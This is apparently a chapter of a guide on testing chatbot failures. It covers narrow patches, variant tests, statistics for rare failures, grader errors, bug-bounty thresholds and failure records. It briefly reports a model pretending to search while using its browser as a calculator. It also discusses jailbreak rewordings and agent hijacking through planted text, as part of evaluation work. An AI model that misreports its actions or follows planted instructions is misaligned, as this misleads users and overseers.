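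A block on particular words often misses their synonyms. In August 2026, a Reddit user complained that searching their own Google Photos library for "weed" or "cannabis" returned nothing, but searching for "hemp" found the pictures. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) reported the complaint, relying only on that user's account.

### Health searches without an AI summary

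In January 2026 the Guardian reported that Google's AI Overviews gave misleading health information. One example was the query "what is the normal range for liver blood tests", which produced a list of numbers that ignored the patient's age, sex and ethnicity. Someone with serious liver disease could have wrongly concluded from it that they were healthy. Google then removed the summaries for that query and for a similar one about liver function tests. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) confirmed that both queries returned only excerpts from ordinary search results.

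The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries* reports that shorter versions of the query, such as "lft reference range", still produced AI Overviews, which Google said it was reviewing. A few hours after the Guardian published these examples, none of the variations it had tried still produced a summary, according to Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation*. Google still offered to answer the same questions in AI Mode, its chatbot-style search.

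The repair therefore seems to have targeted the published examples. Two people who tried "lft reference range" on the same day could have got different results and both reported them accurately. The British Liver Trust (2026), a charity that had been raising the problem since early 2025, welcomed the change but warned that a differently worded question might still produce a misleading summary.

Google told Gizmodo that it makes "broad improvements" where summaries lack context, and also takes action under its policies. It added that its clinicians had found much of the disputed information accurate. Google does not comment on individual removals, so outsiders cannot tell whether it also improved the system that writes the summaries, and the missing summaries for the two liver queries are not evidence that it did.

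### Goblins in the system prompt

OpenAI has documented a case in which it used both a narrow repair and a broad one. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, its models began to use goblins and gremlins in metaphors more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to the training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which rewarded metaphors about creatures. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The habit then spread to responses generated without the personality.

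To remove the cause, OpenAI dropped the reward and filtered examples containing creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and staff saw the same habit when they tested the model in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, so they added a line to Codex's system prompt. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the line, which forbids mentioning goblins, trolls, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant.

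OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, which makes this narrow repair easier to check than those of most other providers. Anyone can run the same request with and without the line and see whether the model still has the habit.

### Strawberries and car washes

For years, people have tested chatbots by asking how many r's are in "strawberry". The answer is three, but chatbots often said two. Such questions are hard for models because they receive text as tokens rather than as individual letters.

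Language Log's *The "Letter Equity Task Force"* found that a version of ChatGPT based on GPT-4o got "strawberry" right but miscounted the e's in three of the first ten words it listed from the Declaration of Independence. In November 2025 the leading models usually answered the strawberry question correctly but still made mistakes with misspelled or invented words, according to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026). The next month, *GPT-5.2 still counts two r’s in strawberry* (Gülen, 2025) reported that OpenAI's newest model got "strawberry" wrong again, and "raspberry" too.

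On 28 April 2026, ChatGPT's account on X announced that the chatbot could "at long last" count the r's in "strawberry" and answer a question about a car wash. Users soon replied that it still failed on "cranberry", which also has three r's. TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple ‘how many “r”s* (2026) reports getting the answer "two", and other users got "one".

The car wash question began on the social network Mastodon in February 2026. A user who wants to wash a car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral all recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed.

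Later models also failed on new problems with the same structure. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the versions of ten models available in July 2026. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted to the user's car, the models chose driving in only 46% of attempts on average. GPT-5.4 got 47% of all the problems in which an object had to be at the destination right, but it did far better on problems with other kinds of unstated requirement.

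In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 problems with a hidden impossibility, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best of the 12 models they tested, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the impossibility and declined to go along with it 54.8% of the time. This figure is a poor guide to everyday use because the researchers rewrote the problems until a strong model failed on them.

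Whether a repair in the system prompt works can also depend on the rest of the prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the car wash question together with an instruction to reason in a set order. With this instruction alone, the model recommended driving in all 100 attempts of a follow-up run. When the instruction was part of a long prompt written for a real product, the model recommended driving in 0 of 20 attempts with one version of the prompt and 6 of 20 with another.

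### Why might a famous prompt start to work?

Many people suspect that companies patch the examples that embarrass them. After the April announcement, 9to5Google's *ChatGPT finally knows how many ‘R’s are in ‘strawberry’* reported suspicions that the answers were *hard-coded*, or written in as fixed rules. "Spelling Bee Embeddings" presents screenshots from January 2026 as evidence that developers had explicitly trained recent models on the strawberry question. The New York Times's report on gorillas said that the industry commonly walls off faulty features instead of fixing them.

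The public evidence does not establish that ChatGPT's answer was hard-coded. A fixed rule should give everyone the same answer, but ChatGPT now answered the car wash question correctly for 9to5Google and wrongly told TechRadar to walk. The two outlets may have used different wording or received different versions. Training on the famous examples would fit these mixed results better, because it makes a right answer more likely without guaranteeing it, but three other explanations also fit.

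A model that has become better at counting letters can still sometimes miscount them in "cranberry", so one failed variant does not rule out a general improvement. The tester needs to know whether the variants fail less often than they used to.

Publicity can also give a model the answer, a problem known as *contamination*. The car wash question drew 943 comments on the discussion site Hacker News, many of them about the requirement that the models had missed. A company may train its next model on that discussion without anyone deciding to fix the fault. A chatbot with web search can find the answer even sooner. When TechRadar asked Grok about the car wash, Grok gave a good answer and added that the question had become a popular test. It must have learned this from its training or from a search, but its reply doesn't show whether it would have failed without that information. The liver queries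 had a similar problem, since the Guardian's own article was the top result in several searches for them.

A model whose training data end in January 2026, before the public discussion of the car wash question, cannot have learned the answer from that discussion unless the developer added later material. Turning off web search prevents the model from looking up the answer during the test.

Finally, the correct answer may be luck. For its *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, the AI company Opper asked each model the car wash question once, then ten more times. Sonar answered correctly the first time, then got 0 out of 10 right. Kimi K2.5 also started with a correct answer, then got 5 out of 10. GLM-4.7 got the first one wrong, then 6 out of 10 right. Someone who asked Sonar once before an update and once after could easily have reported a change that never happened.

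### How to run a variant test

A variant test compares the famous prompt with others that should trigger the same fault. It needs four groups of prompts:

1. The original prompt, with its full context.
2. Light rewordings, which change the phrasing but leave the problem and its answer the same.
3. New problems with the same structure but different details, which nobody has published.
4. Unrelated controls, which test ordinary ability and should not trigger the fault.

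The tester should write all the prompts and the scoring rule before seeing any answers, then run each prompt many times in new conversations with web search off. If an older snapshot is still available, the tester should run the same prompts on it to see whether the new problems triggered the fault before the repair. Without that comparison, the tester can't rule out that the new problems are harder than the original.

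A model can also pass for the wrong reason. If it has learned to say "drive" whenever a question mentions walking, it will get the car wash problem and every similar one right. Li and colleagues therefore paired each problem with a nearly identical one in which the hidden requirement no longer applied. For example, someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash can walk there. Claude Opus 4.6 respected the requirement in every attempt at the original problems, but chose the more cautious option in 18% of attempts at the altered ones, compared with 10% for the human raters.

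One attempted repair failed on the same pairs. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first had raised the share of questions it answered correctly in all ten attempts from 65.8% to 74.8% on an earlier, less controlled set. On the pairs, the instruction did not help the model respect real requirements, and the model applied imaginary ones more often.

The grader should have the correct answer to each variant, not just the answer to the famous prompt. Li and colleagues had a model grade the answers and told it about the original requirement. On problems where that requirement did not apply, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong.

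### A worked example

Suppose the parent's conversation spreads widely, and a month later the provider releases a new version. A tester still has access to the older snapshot and prepares five sets of prompts. In the new problems, for instance, a gardener describes a plant food as ready-mixed and then corrects this to a concentrate ten times as strong. In the harmless corrections, the gardener only corrects the colour of the bottle, so the amount should stay the same. These are the invented results:

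| Prompts | Failures in 200 attempts, older snapshot | Failures in 200 attempts, current version |
|---|---|---|
| The parent's conversation | 45 | 0 |
| 10 light rewordings, 20 attempts each | 42 | 3 |
| 20 new problems with a corrected strength, 10 attempts each | 47 | 44 |
| 20 problems with a harmless correction, 10 attempts each | 4 | 5 |
| 20 unrelated calculations, 10 attempts each | 6 | 5 |

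The original prompt failed in 22.5% of attempts with the older snapshot. The newer snapshot answered it correctly 200 times in a row, which would be practically impossible at the old failure rate, so luck cannot explain the improvement. The rewordings improved almost as much, which makes a filter for the exact words unlikely. But the model failed on the new problems about as often as before. The drop from 47 to 44 is well within the range of chance, although a real improvement of a few percentage points is possible. The last two rows barely changed, so the model has neither become better at arithmetic in general nor started to change its answer after every correction.

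The repair is therefore narrow. The parent's question is now safe to ask, but someone who corrects the strength of a different product faces nearly the same risk as before. The tester could analyze the new medicine problems separately to see whether the repair works for other doses.

The table does not show that anyone intended a narrow repair, because three different histories would produce these numbers. An engineer may have added the parent's conversation to the training data to end the bad publicity. The company may instead have collected web pages where hundreds of people had posted the conversation with the correct dose. Or it may have trained the model on many kinds of correction, hoping to remove the whole fault, but the model learned only the cases closest to the famous one. Only the provider's records could distinguish these histories.

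If the original prompt passed but even light rewordings failed, a filter or a memorized answer would be more likely. If the harmless corrections had started to fail, the provider would have replaced one fault with another.

Publishing the new problems spoils them for later tests, because they can enter training data in the same way as the original. "Cranberry" is now nearly as well known a test word as "strawberry". A tester who plans to repeat the experiment should keep some problems private.

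### When is a narrow repair justified?

A narrow repair can protect people while engineers look for the cause. If a chatbot tells parents to give a child ten times the correct dose of a medicine, the provider should block that answer immediately, even if retraining the model will take months. The goblin instruction was also a stopgap, though the fault it addressed was harmless.

A block can also be reasonable when people lose little by it. Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher who worked with the Google Photos team after the gorilla incident, told The New York Times that she had supported removing the label "at least for a while". Few people need to search for gorillas, and another mistake would have been deeply offensive. But the block lasted at least eight years, and a company has less reason to finish the repair once a block has stopped the complaints.

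Blocks can also harm people who had nothing to do with the original fault. "David Mayer" is a common name, and a teacher with a student of that name could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. Attackers can exploit a block too. According to Ars Technica, Riley Goodside of Scale AI showed that an image with the name in barely legible letters could stop a ChatGPT conversation without the user knowing why.

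A provider that does not disclose a narrow repair misleads people who test the prompt later. Some will conclude that the original report was false, like the commenters who accused the parent of forgery. Others will conclude that the model has improved, and may trust it with a question the repair does not cover. The provider could prevent both mistakes by publishing a notice that gives the date of the repair, lists the affected prompts and states that the underlying fault remains.

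Providers have reasons to withhold some details. A full list of blocked phrases could help people get around a filter that stops dangerous instructions, and a list of blocked names could expose people who had asked for privacy. Even then, a provider can disclose that a block exists and what kind of failure it covers. These reasons hardly apply to questions about a liver test or a dose of fever medicine, where anyone who gets around the block is probably a patient or parent who worded the question differently.

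## How many attempts does a reproduction need?

The three readers could all have received the correct dose even if the provider had fixed nothing. If a chatbot gives the tenfold overdose in one answer out of twenty, three people who each ask once will all get the correct dose 86% of the time. The number of attempts a tester needs depends on the failure rate. That rate is usually unknown, so the tester has to choose the lowest rate that would matter and make enough attempts to catch a failure that common.

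### The chance of seeing a failure at least once

If the failure rate is *p*, each attempt passes with probability 1 − *p*. When attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others, the chance that all *n* of them pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

At a failure rate of 2%, twenty attempts all pass with probability 0.98^20, or 67%, so the tester has only a 33% chance of seeing the failure. For a 95% chance, 0.98^*n* must be at most 0.05. This requires *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 = 148.3, so the tester needs 149 attempts.

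| Failure rate | Chance in 3 attempts | Chance in 20 attempts | Chance in 100 attempts | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 5 |
| 5% | 14% | 64% | 99% | 59 |
| 2% | 6% | 33% | 87% | 149 |
| 1% | 3% | 18% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2% | 10% | 2,995 |
| 0.001% | 0.003% | 0.02% | 0.1% | About 300,000 |

The public makes far more attempts than any tester. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses appears about ten times a day in a product that people use a million times a day, but 1,000 test attempts have only a 1% chance of catching it. A provider's staff could run a test that looks thorough, find nothing and still receive genuine complaints every day.

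In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five open models. With one greedy answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1, the model complied at least once with 74.0%.

### What can zero failures rule out?

A tester who sees no failures can't conclude that the rate is zero but can put an upper limit on it. The limit is the rate at which *n* passes in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

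$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = -2.996$$

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This result is called the *rule of three*. After *n* attempts without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The limit is 3% after a hundred correct answers and 0.3% after a thousand. The 95% is how often the method would give a correct limit over many repeated tests, not the probability that the true rate is below the limit from one test.

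The approximation is accurate above about 30 attempts. For three attempts the exact limit is 63%, so the readers' correct answers are good evidence only that the chatbot gives the overdose no more often than that.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) estimated how often models fail on simple mathematics questions built from templates, using up to a million evaluations per template. When a model never failed, the paper gave a range of 0 to 0.00053% for its failure rate. The upper limit is 5.3/*n* instead of 3/*n*, which matches a stricter confidence level of 99.5%. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.0254% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B 0.0614%. A test of 1,000 questions would probably have missed both the failures and the difference.

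### How precise is a measured rate?

When a failure appears, the tester should report a range as well as a percentage. The *exact binomial interval*, or Clopper–Pearson interval, uses only the counts. For *k* failures in *n* attempts, its lower limit is the failure rate at which *k* or more failures would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the rate at which *k* or fewer would.

Many published tests of language models use a simpler formula based on the normal distribution, which adds and subtracts 1.96 times the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The two methods can give very different results for rare failures:

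| Result | Simple formula | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 20 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 17% |
| 1 failure in 20 | −5% to 15% | 0.1% to 25% |
| 10 failures in 200 | 2.0% to 8.0% | 2.4% to 9.0% |

(The first exact limit is 17%, and not the 15% that the rule of three gives, because the two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% error at each end.)

The simple formula, based on the central limit theorem, can produce an interval that extends below zero, and after twenty attempts without a failure it wrongly implies that the model never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested interval formulas on simulated data with a known true rate. With 100 attempts, the simple formula's "95%" interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with smaller samples. They prefer the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one to the exact interval,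 which is usually wider than it needs to be. For 1 failure in 20, the Wilson interval runs from 0.9% to 24%. Choosing among these three intervals matters much less than avoiding the simple formula, and free statistical software calculates all of them.

Measuring a failure rate precisely takes more attempts than seeing the failure once. A tester who expects a rate of 5% needs about 60 attempts to be fairly sure of seeing the failure at least once, but about 450 to estimate the rate to within 2 percentage points.

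### Did the failure rate change?

Small counts are even less informative when a tester compares two of them. In the study of a pseudo-scientific claim described earlier, Scarso and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 Chat refused to rate the claim in 6 of 20 API runs in November 2025 and in 3 of 20 the following February, an apparent drop from 30% to 15%.

*Fisher's exact test* works like the permutation test, but it calculates the probability of every possible split instead of shuffling the results. The model refused 9 times in 40 runs. If those refusals had fallen into the two rounds at random, a split at least as uneven as 6 and 3 would have occurred 45% of the time. The *p*-value is therefore 0.45, which is no evidence of a change.

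It is not good evidence of stability either. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 15%, the researchers would have needed about 130 runs in each round. With 6 refusals in the first 20 runs, the difference would have been significant at the usual 5% level only if the model had never refused in February. A single refusal would have given a *p*-value of 0.09.

The comparison with the next version is also less certain than it looks. GPT-5.2 Chat refused in none of its 20 runs in February, and Scarso and colleagues conclude that the tendency to refuse had eroded. The *p*-value is 0.23 when this result is compared with the older model's 3 refusals in the same round, and 0.02 when it is compared with that model's 9 refusals in both rounds combined. The second comparison is probably better because it uses more data, but a tester should choose between them before seeing the results.

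### Estimating failures that are too rare to sample

When a failure occurs once in 100,000 answers or less often, repeating the prompt until it recurs is too expensive for most testers. Researchers have developed several ways to estimate such low rates from smaller samples.

Some prompts are much riskier than others, and Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They measure each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single answer to it shows the bad behaviour, and extrapolate from the ten riskiest prompts. They find that if *Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* reaches, −log *Q*(*n*) tends to shrink as a power of *n*, so each tenfold increase in *n* multiplies −log *Q*(*n*) by about the same fraction.

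In an invented example, one prompt in 100 has at least a 0.1% (10^−3) chance of producing an overdose, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% (10^−2) chance. The exponent shrinks by a third, from −3 to −2. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold step, one prompt in 10,000 has at least a 4.6% chance, and one in 100,000 has at least a 13% chance. Testers can therefore use 1,000 prompts to estimate the risk from more dangerous prompts that they did not test.

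In their tests of requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the researchers used 900 samples to forecast the risk at 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. That is accurate enough to help decide whether a problem deserves attention, but too rough to determine whether an update halved a failure rate. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes less computation than checking for any harmful answer. The researchers also assumed that future prompts would resemble the tested ones.

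Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling* to estimate how often a single prompt leads to a failure. They alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves often, sample from the copy, and weight each answer to correct for the alteration. For instance, if the altered copy gives a certain overdose answer 20% of the time and the original gives it 0.01% of the time, each such answer counts as 0.0005 of a failure. A sample of 500 would contain about 100 of them, which add up to 0.05 failures in 500 attempts, or 0.01%. In their experiments, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's weights, so an outsider cannot use it on ChatGPT.

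An outsider can apply the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) to a commercial model, because it needs only prompts and answers. The method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If 10% of prompts produce a long answer, 10% of those produce a very long one, and 10% of those produce an extremely long one, then the probability of an extremely long answer is 0.1%. At each stage, the software searches for new prompts near those that have already reached that level. With as few as 200 evaluations, the method estimated how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce excessively long output. However, the prompts were artificial strings of tokens, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the results do not estimate how often real users will see the behaviour.

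These methods can also fail without an obvious sign. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion in very small models. Some existing methods never found a prompt that caused the event, so they estimated its probability as zero. Another avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. The better choice depends on which error would do more harm. Someone checking for a fatal overdose should prefer an estimate that is too high, but a team with limited time may not want to investigate false alarms.

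Providers can replay real conversations, which outsiders mostly cannot do. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took past ChatGPT conversations and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They used the results to forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. Most forecasts for this and two earlier models were within a factor of two to five of the rates they later measured in use. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of this error to differences between their simulation and the real product.

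Even OpenAI's simulations can be too small to catch rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a simulation of 1 million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs in one of 10 million. By the formula above, the chance of seeing it is about 10%. A provider that says it could not find a reported failure should therefore state the lowest rate its search could reliably have detected. Williams and colleagues did this for new kinds of misbehaviour. They sampled about 700,000 replies and assumed that their audit would detect anything that appeared at least ten times, which gave a threshold of about 0.003%.

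### When 100 attempts are worth less than 100

All of these formulas assume independent attempts. If a tester asks the same question 100 times in one conversation, the earlier answers are in the model's context, and the model will tend to repeat them. If the first answer largely determines the rest, the 100 answers are closer to one attempt than to 100. This is another reason to start a new session for every attempt, with no memory of earlier ones.

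Caching can cause a similar problem. Some applications save a finished answer and return it to the next person who sends the same request, so a hundred copies count as one attempt. Long answers that match word for word at an ordinary temperature are a warning sign. Many providers also cache the processing of a repeated prompt, which is harmless here because the model still samples a new answer.

The timing of attempts also matters. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, sent the same physics problem to one fixed snapshot of GPT-4o ten times every three hours for almost three months and scored all 6,930 answers. Average scores followed daily and weekly rhythms, which accounted for about 20% of the variation in the series and moved the score by up to 14 points on a scale of 100. They suggest that server load may be responsible, but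 they had no data from OpenAI's servers, and other tasks or models may behave differently. Still, 200 attempts on one Tuesday morning give a narrow interval that may apply only to that morning, and spreading them over a week costs no more.

Repeating the parent's exact conversation measures only that conversation's failure rate, which can be very different from the rates for other wordings. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the target. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 would comply about once in a million answers. For the most effective of the 25 rewordings, they estimated 19%. A typical rewording has a smaller effect, but a tester who repeated only the original request could make thousands of attempts without seeing a failure.

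Attempts with the same wording resemble one another, so 200 attempts spread over ten wordings contain less information about parents in general than 200 attempts with 200 wordings. A standard formula gives the number of independent attempts that would be equally informative:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here *m* is the number of attempts per wording and *ρ* measures how alike the results for one wording are, from 0 to 1. With ten wordings, 20 attempts per wording and a *ρ* of only 0.1, the 200 attempts give as much information as 69 independent ones. If *ρ* is 1, so that each wording always passes or always fails, they give as much as ten. When money is limited, adding wordings is usually better than adding repetitions. Bowyer and colleagues found that a common correction for grouped attempts is unreliable in small samples, and they recommend a Bayesian model for that case.

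*Controls* help separate the reported failure from a general problem. For the fever medicine, a control could be a simple dosing question that the model normally answers correctly. The tester should mix the control with the reported prompt in random order, so that a faulty server affects both. Scarso and colleagues randomized the order of their API runs and included two control statements, which every model rated correctly. If the controls had also failed, the disputed claim would no longer have been the obvious cause.

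Normal variation in a live product can look like the effect of an update. Williams and colleagues found that the typical misbehaviour rate differed more between weeks of one model's deployment than between that model and its successor. Changes to system prompts may explain some of this variation. A before-and-after comparison therefore needs several measurements on each side of the update.

### When to stop and how to check the grader

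A tester should decide when to stop before the first attempt. Stopping at the first failure is a sensible way to learn whether a failure can happen, but it exaggerates the rate. If the true rate is 2%, testers who stop at the first failure and divide one by the number of attempts will report about 8% on average. Someone who wants to discredit the original report can bias the result the other way by stopping after 20 clean attempts and claiming the failure doesn't exist.

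Checking repeatedly for a significant difference causes a similar error. A tester who compares two versions after every batch and stops as soon as the *p*-value falls below 0.05 will find false differences far more than 5% of the time, and close to 20% of the time with ten checks.

A simple plan has two stages. In the first, the tester makes up to 149 attempts and stops at the first failure, which gives a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 2% of attempts. If one appears, the tester runs a fixed number of new attempts, perhaps 450, and uses only those to estimate the failure rate.

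Publishing an analysis plan in advance lets readers see departures from it. Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts and statistical tests before looking at how GPT-5.4 behaved in use. They later found an error in a method they were comparing with their own. Correcting it strengthened that method and raised the *p*-value for their own method's advantage from 0.006 to 0.047. They reported both figures and said that the corrected result should not count as confirmation because they had already seen the data.

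When failures are rare, grading errors can outnumber them. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) separates the definition of a failure from the method of observing it, and lists the judge as a separate source of uncertainty. Suppose 10 out of 2,000 answers contain an overdose, and an automatic grader catches 9 of them but also flags 1% of the correct answers. It will report about 29 failures, 20 of them false, so the apparent rate is almost three times the true one. The same problem could inflate the results of Angell and colleagues. If a judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would have at least one apparent failure after 10,000 samples each, even if the model never failed.

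A person should therefore read every flagged answer, which is easy with only 29. Finding the failures the grader missed is harder. If the tester reads 200 of the 1,971 unflagged answers and finds no overdose, the rate could still be as high as 1.5% by the rule of three, or about 30 missed overdoses. For medicine doses, a program can avoid much of this uncertainty by extracting the number from each answer and comparing it with the safe maximum. Flattery and bad advice can't be checked this way, so two people should grade a sample independently and report how often they agree.

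### Why do bug bounties set a threshold?

Companies that pay for reports of failures have to decide how often a failure must recur to qualify. OpenAI requires attacks that hijack agents through planted text to succeed at least 50% of the time, which makes reports quick to check. At a 50% success rate, a reviewer who makes five attempts has a 97% chance of seeing the attack succeed at least once. If a failure occurs only 2% of the time, the reviewer needs 149 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it.

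The threshold also excludes dangerous attacks. If 10,000 agents read a web page with planted text, an attack that succeeds 5% of the time would hijack 500 of them.

Meeting the 50% threshold in a small test is weak evidence that the true success rate is that high. With five successes in ten attempts, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 81%. An attack that works 30% of the time will meet the threshold in about 15% of ten-attempt tests, and one that works half the time will fall short in 38% of them. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is above 50%, a researcher needs 9 successes in 10 attempts, or 59 in 100. OpenAI did not specify a number of attempts in its announcement, so a researcher near the threshold should make at least 100 and submit all the results.

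The 50% rule applies only to these attacks. For other harmful actions by agents, OpenAI asks for evidence of "plausible and material harm" and sets no minimum rate. It excludes general jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety rules, although it sometimes runs private programmes for particular kinds of harm. It may also reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a clear remedy. The parent's overdose would have to qualify under that last provision, and a 1% rate would not automatically rule it out.

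The contest at DEF CON used a different standard. McGregor and colleagues report that its judges assessed each submission for *significance* (whether the problem mattered), *evidence* (whether the data supported it) and *consistency* (whether it violated the model's documentation). They wanted evidence that a whole class of prompts caused the problem, and they set no minimum failure rate. A weakness that affected many prompts at a low rate could therefore in principle earn the larger bounty, while a single prompt that worked every time could satisfy a 50% rule and earn only the smaller one, or nothing.

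This standard is closer to what other users need to know, but applying it takes a lot of work. Participants submitted 200 reports in two days, and McGregor and colleagues compare judging each one to a small peer review. The judges sent most reports back after a quick check, usually because the report showed a single example of a known weakness. The $50 payments for single prompts also attracted mass-produced jailbreaks, so after the first day the judges accepted jailbreaks only as evidence of a more general flaw. One security engineer who started with single prompts learned to document systematic failures and won $2,350 of the $7,400 the contest paid out.

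Participants had to describe in free text which outputs were harmful, because the software gave them no way to label each answer as safe or unsafe. McGregor and colleagues call such labelling the most useful feature they could add. The available automatic scores caused more confusion than they resolved.

The contest software recorded every prompt and answer, including those a participant left out of the report. Complete records matter because selective reporting can defeat any threshold. An attack that works 20% of the time has only a 3% chance of succeeding five or more times in ten attempts. But someone who runs 20 sets of ten has a 49% chance of getting at least one that meets a 50% threshold, and can submit only that set. Spot checks at DEF CON found several reports whose arguments did not match the recorded data.

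## What should be recorded and archived when a failure appears?

The contest software at DEF CON saved every prompt and answer, but the parent has to collect the evidence by hand, and some of it disappears quickly. The chatbot may store a new memory the next morning, the owner of a web page may correct it, and the provider may change the system without changing the model's name.

A failure report should include the date, because a system can change while its model name stays the same. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026, and three days later it fixed an image-encoding bug that had made both models worse at understanding pictures. Suppose a parent photographed a medicine bottle on 23 September, and an app built on GPT-6 Luna misread the label. Someone who sent the same photograph on 26 September would have used the repaired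 system under the same model name. If the parent's report gave no date, nobody could connect the misreading with the bug.

### What to write down on the day

The table lists what a reporter should record and why. The last column contains invented entries for the fever-medicine report.

| Item | Why a tester needs it | The parent's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation as text | Earlier messages may have caused the failure, and retyping from an image introduces mistakes | Six messages in a text file; the parent first named syrup, then corrected this to drops |
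| The error | Other people need to know which answer would have been right | The chatbot said 5 ml; the leaflet for these drops says 0.5 ml |
| Time and time zone | They show which updates and server faults were in effect | 3 March 2026, 21:14, Dublin (UTC+0) |
| Access route | The app, the website and the API can behave differently | The provider's phone app, with its version number |
| Model name shown and identifier returned | One name can cover several models | The app showed a product name and no identifier |
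| Settings | Reasoning modes, temperature and custom instructions can change the answer | Default mode; no custom instructions; no temperature control in the app |
| Account tier | Free and paying users may get different models | Free, with no message about a usage limit |
| Memory | Stored facts enter the context | On; the parent copied the list, which mentions infant drops |
| Country and language | Filters and features vary by country, and a translation is a different prompt | Ireland; English |
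| Tools and retrieved pages | A wrong page can cause a wrong answer | Web search on; the parent saved the address and text of the one page cited |
| Attempts and failures | A failure rate needs both numbers | After the first failure, 1 more when the parent replayed the conversation in 10 new chats |

In the last row, the parent leaves out the answer that prompted the report. Including it would give 2 failures in 11 attempts and exaggerate the rate, because the parent started counting only after seeing a wrong answer. Ten attempts are too few to measure the rate well, but together with the original answer they show that the chatbot recommended the overdose twice in one evening. If the parent doesn't know something, "unknown" is a better entry than a guess.

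The account tier can determine which model a tester should look for. The "chat-latest" alias in OpenAI's API points to the newest model in ChatGPT. OpenAI updated it four times between 24 June and 24 November 2026. By November it pointed to the latest model for Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users, so a report from a free account might concern a different model.

People who use an API can save more, because each response includes technical details. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, these include an identifier for the response, the model's name and the time in seconds since the start of 1970, which avoids confusion over time zones. The response can also include the service tier, or type of processing, that OpenAI used. This may differ from the tier the developer requested, so testers should save both the request and the response. They can also attach labels to a request,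 such as the attempt number.

The system fingerprint is no longer a dependable part of this record. OpenAI has deprecated it, meaning the company discourages its use and may remove it, and the sample response for GPT-6.2 Astra does not include one. Testers who receive a fingerprint should still save it, but a missing one does not indicate a mistake.

The record should also include the API version. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains that the API version dated 21 October 2026 rejects any request that sets a temperature. Earlier versions still accept the setting for some older models, so the same request to Claude Opus 4.6 can work under one API version and fail under another.

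### What do developers need from a report?

Most reporting forms lack separate fields for the version, access route and location. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that the model's name is not enough because "Claude", for example, could refer to several model families, versions and modes. The 12 forms in the study ranged from 7 fields for one of OpenAI's to 53 for MITRE ATLAS, which collects reports of attacks on AI systems.

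Several developers also wanted a better way to identify the session, such as an automatically generated link. If the provider still has its logs, it could use the link to find the snapshot and system prompt that the parent never saw.

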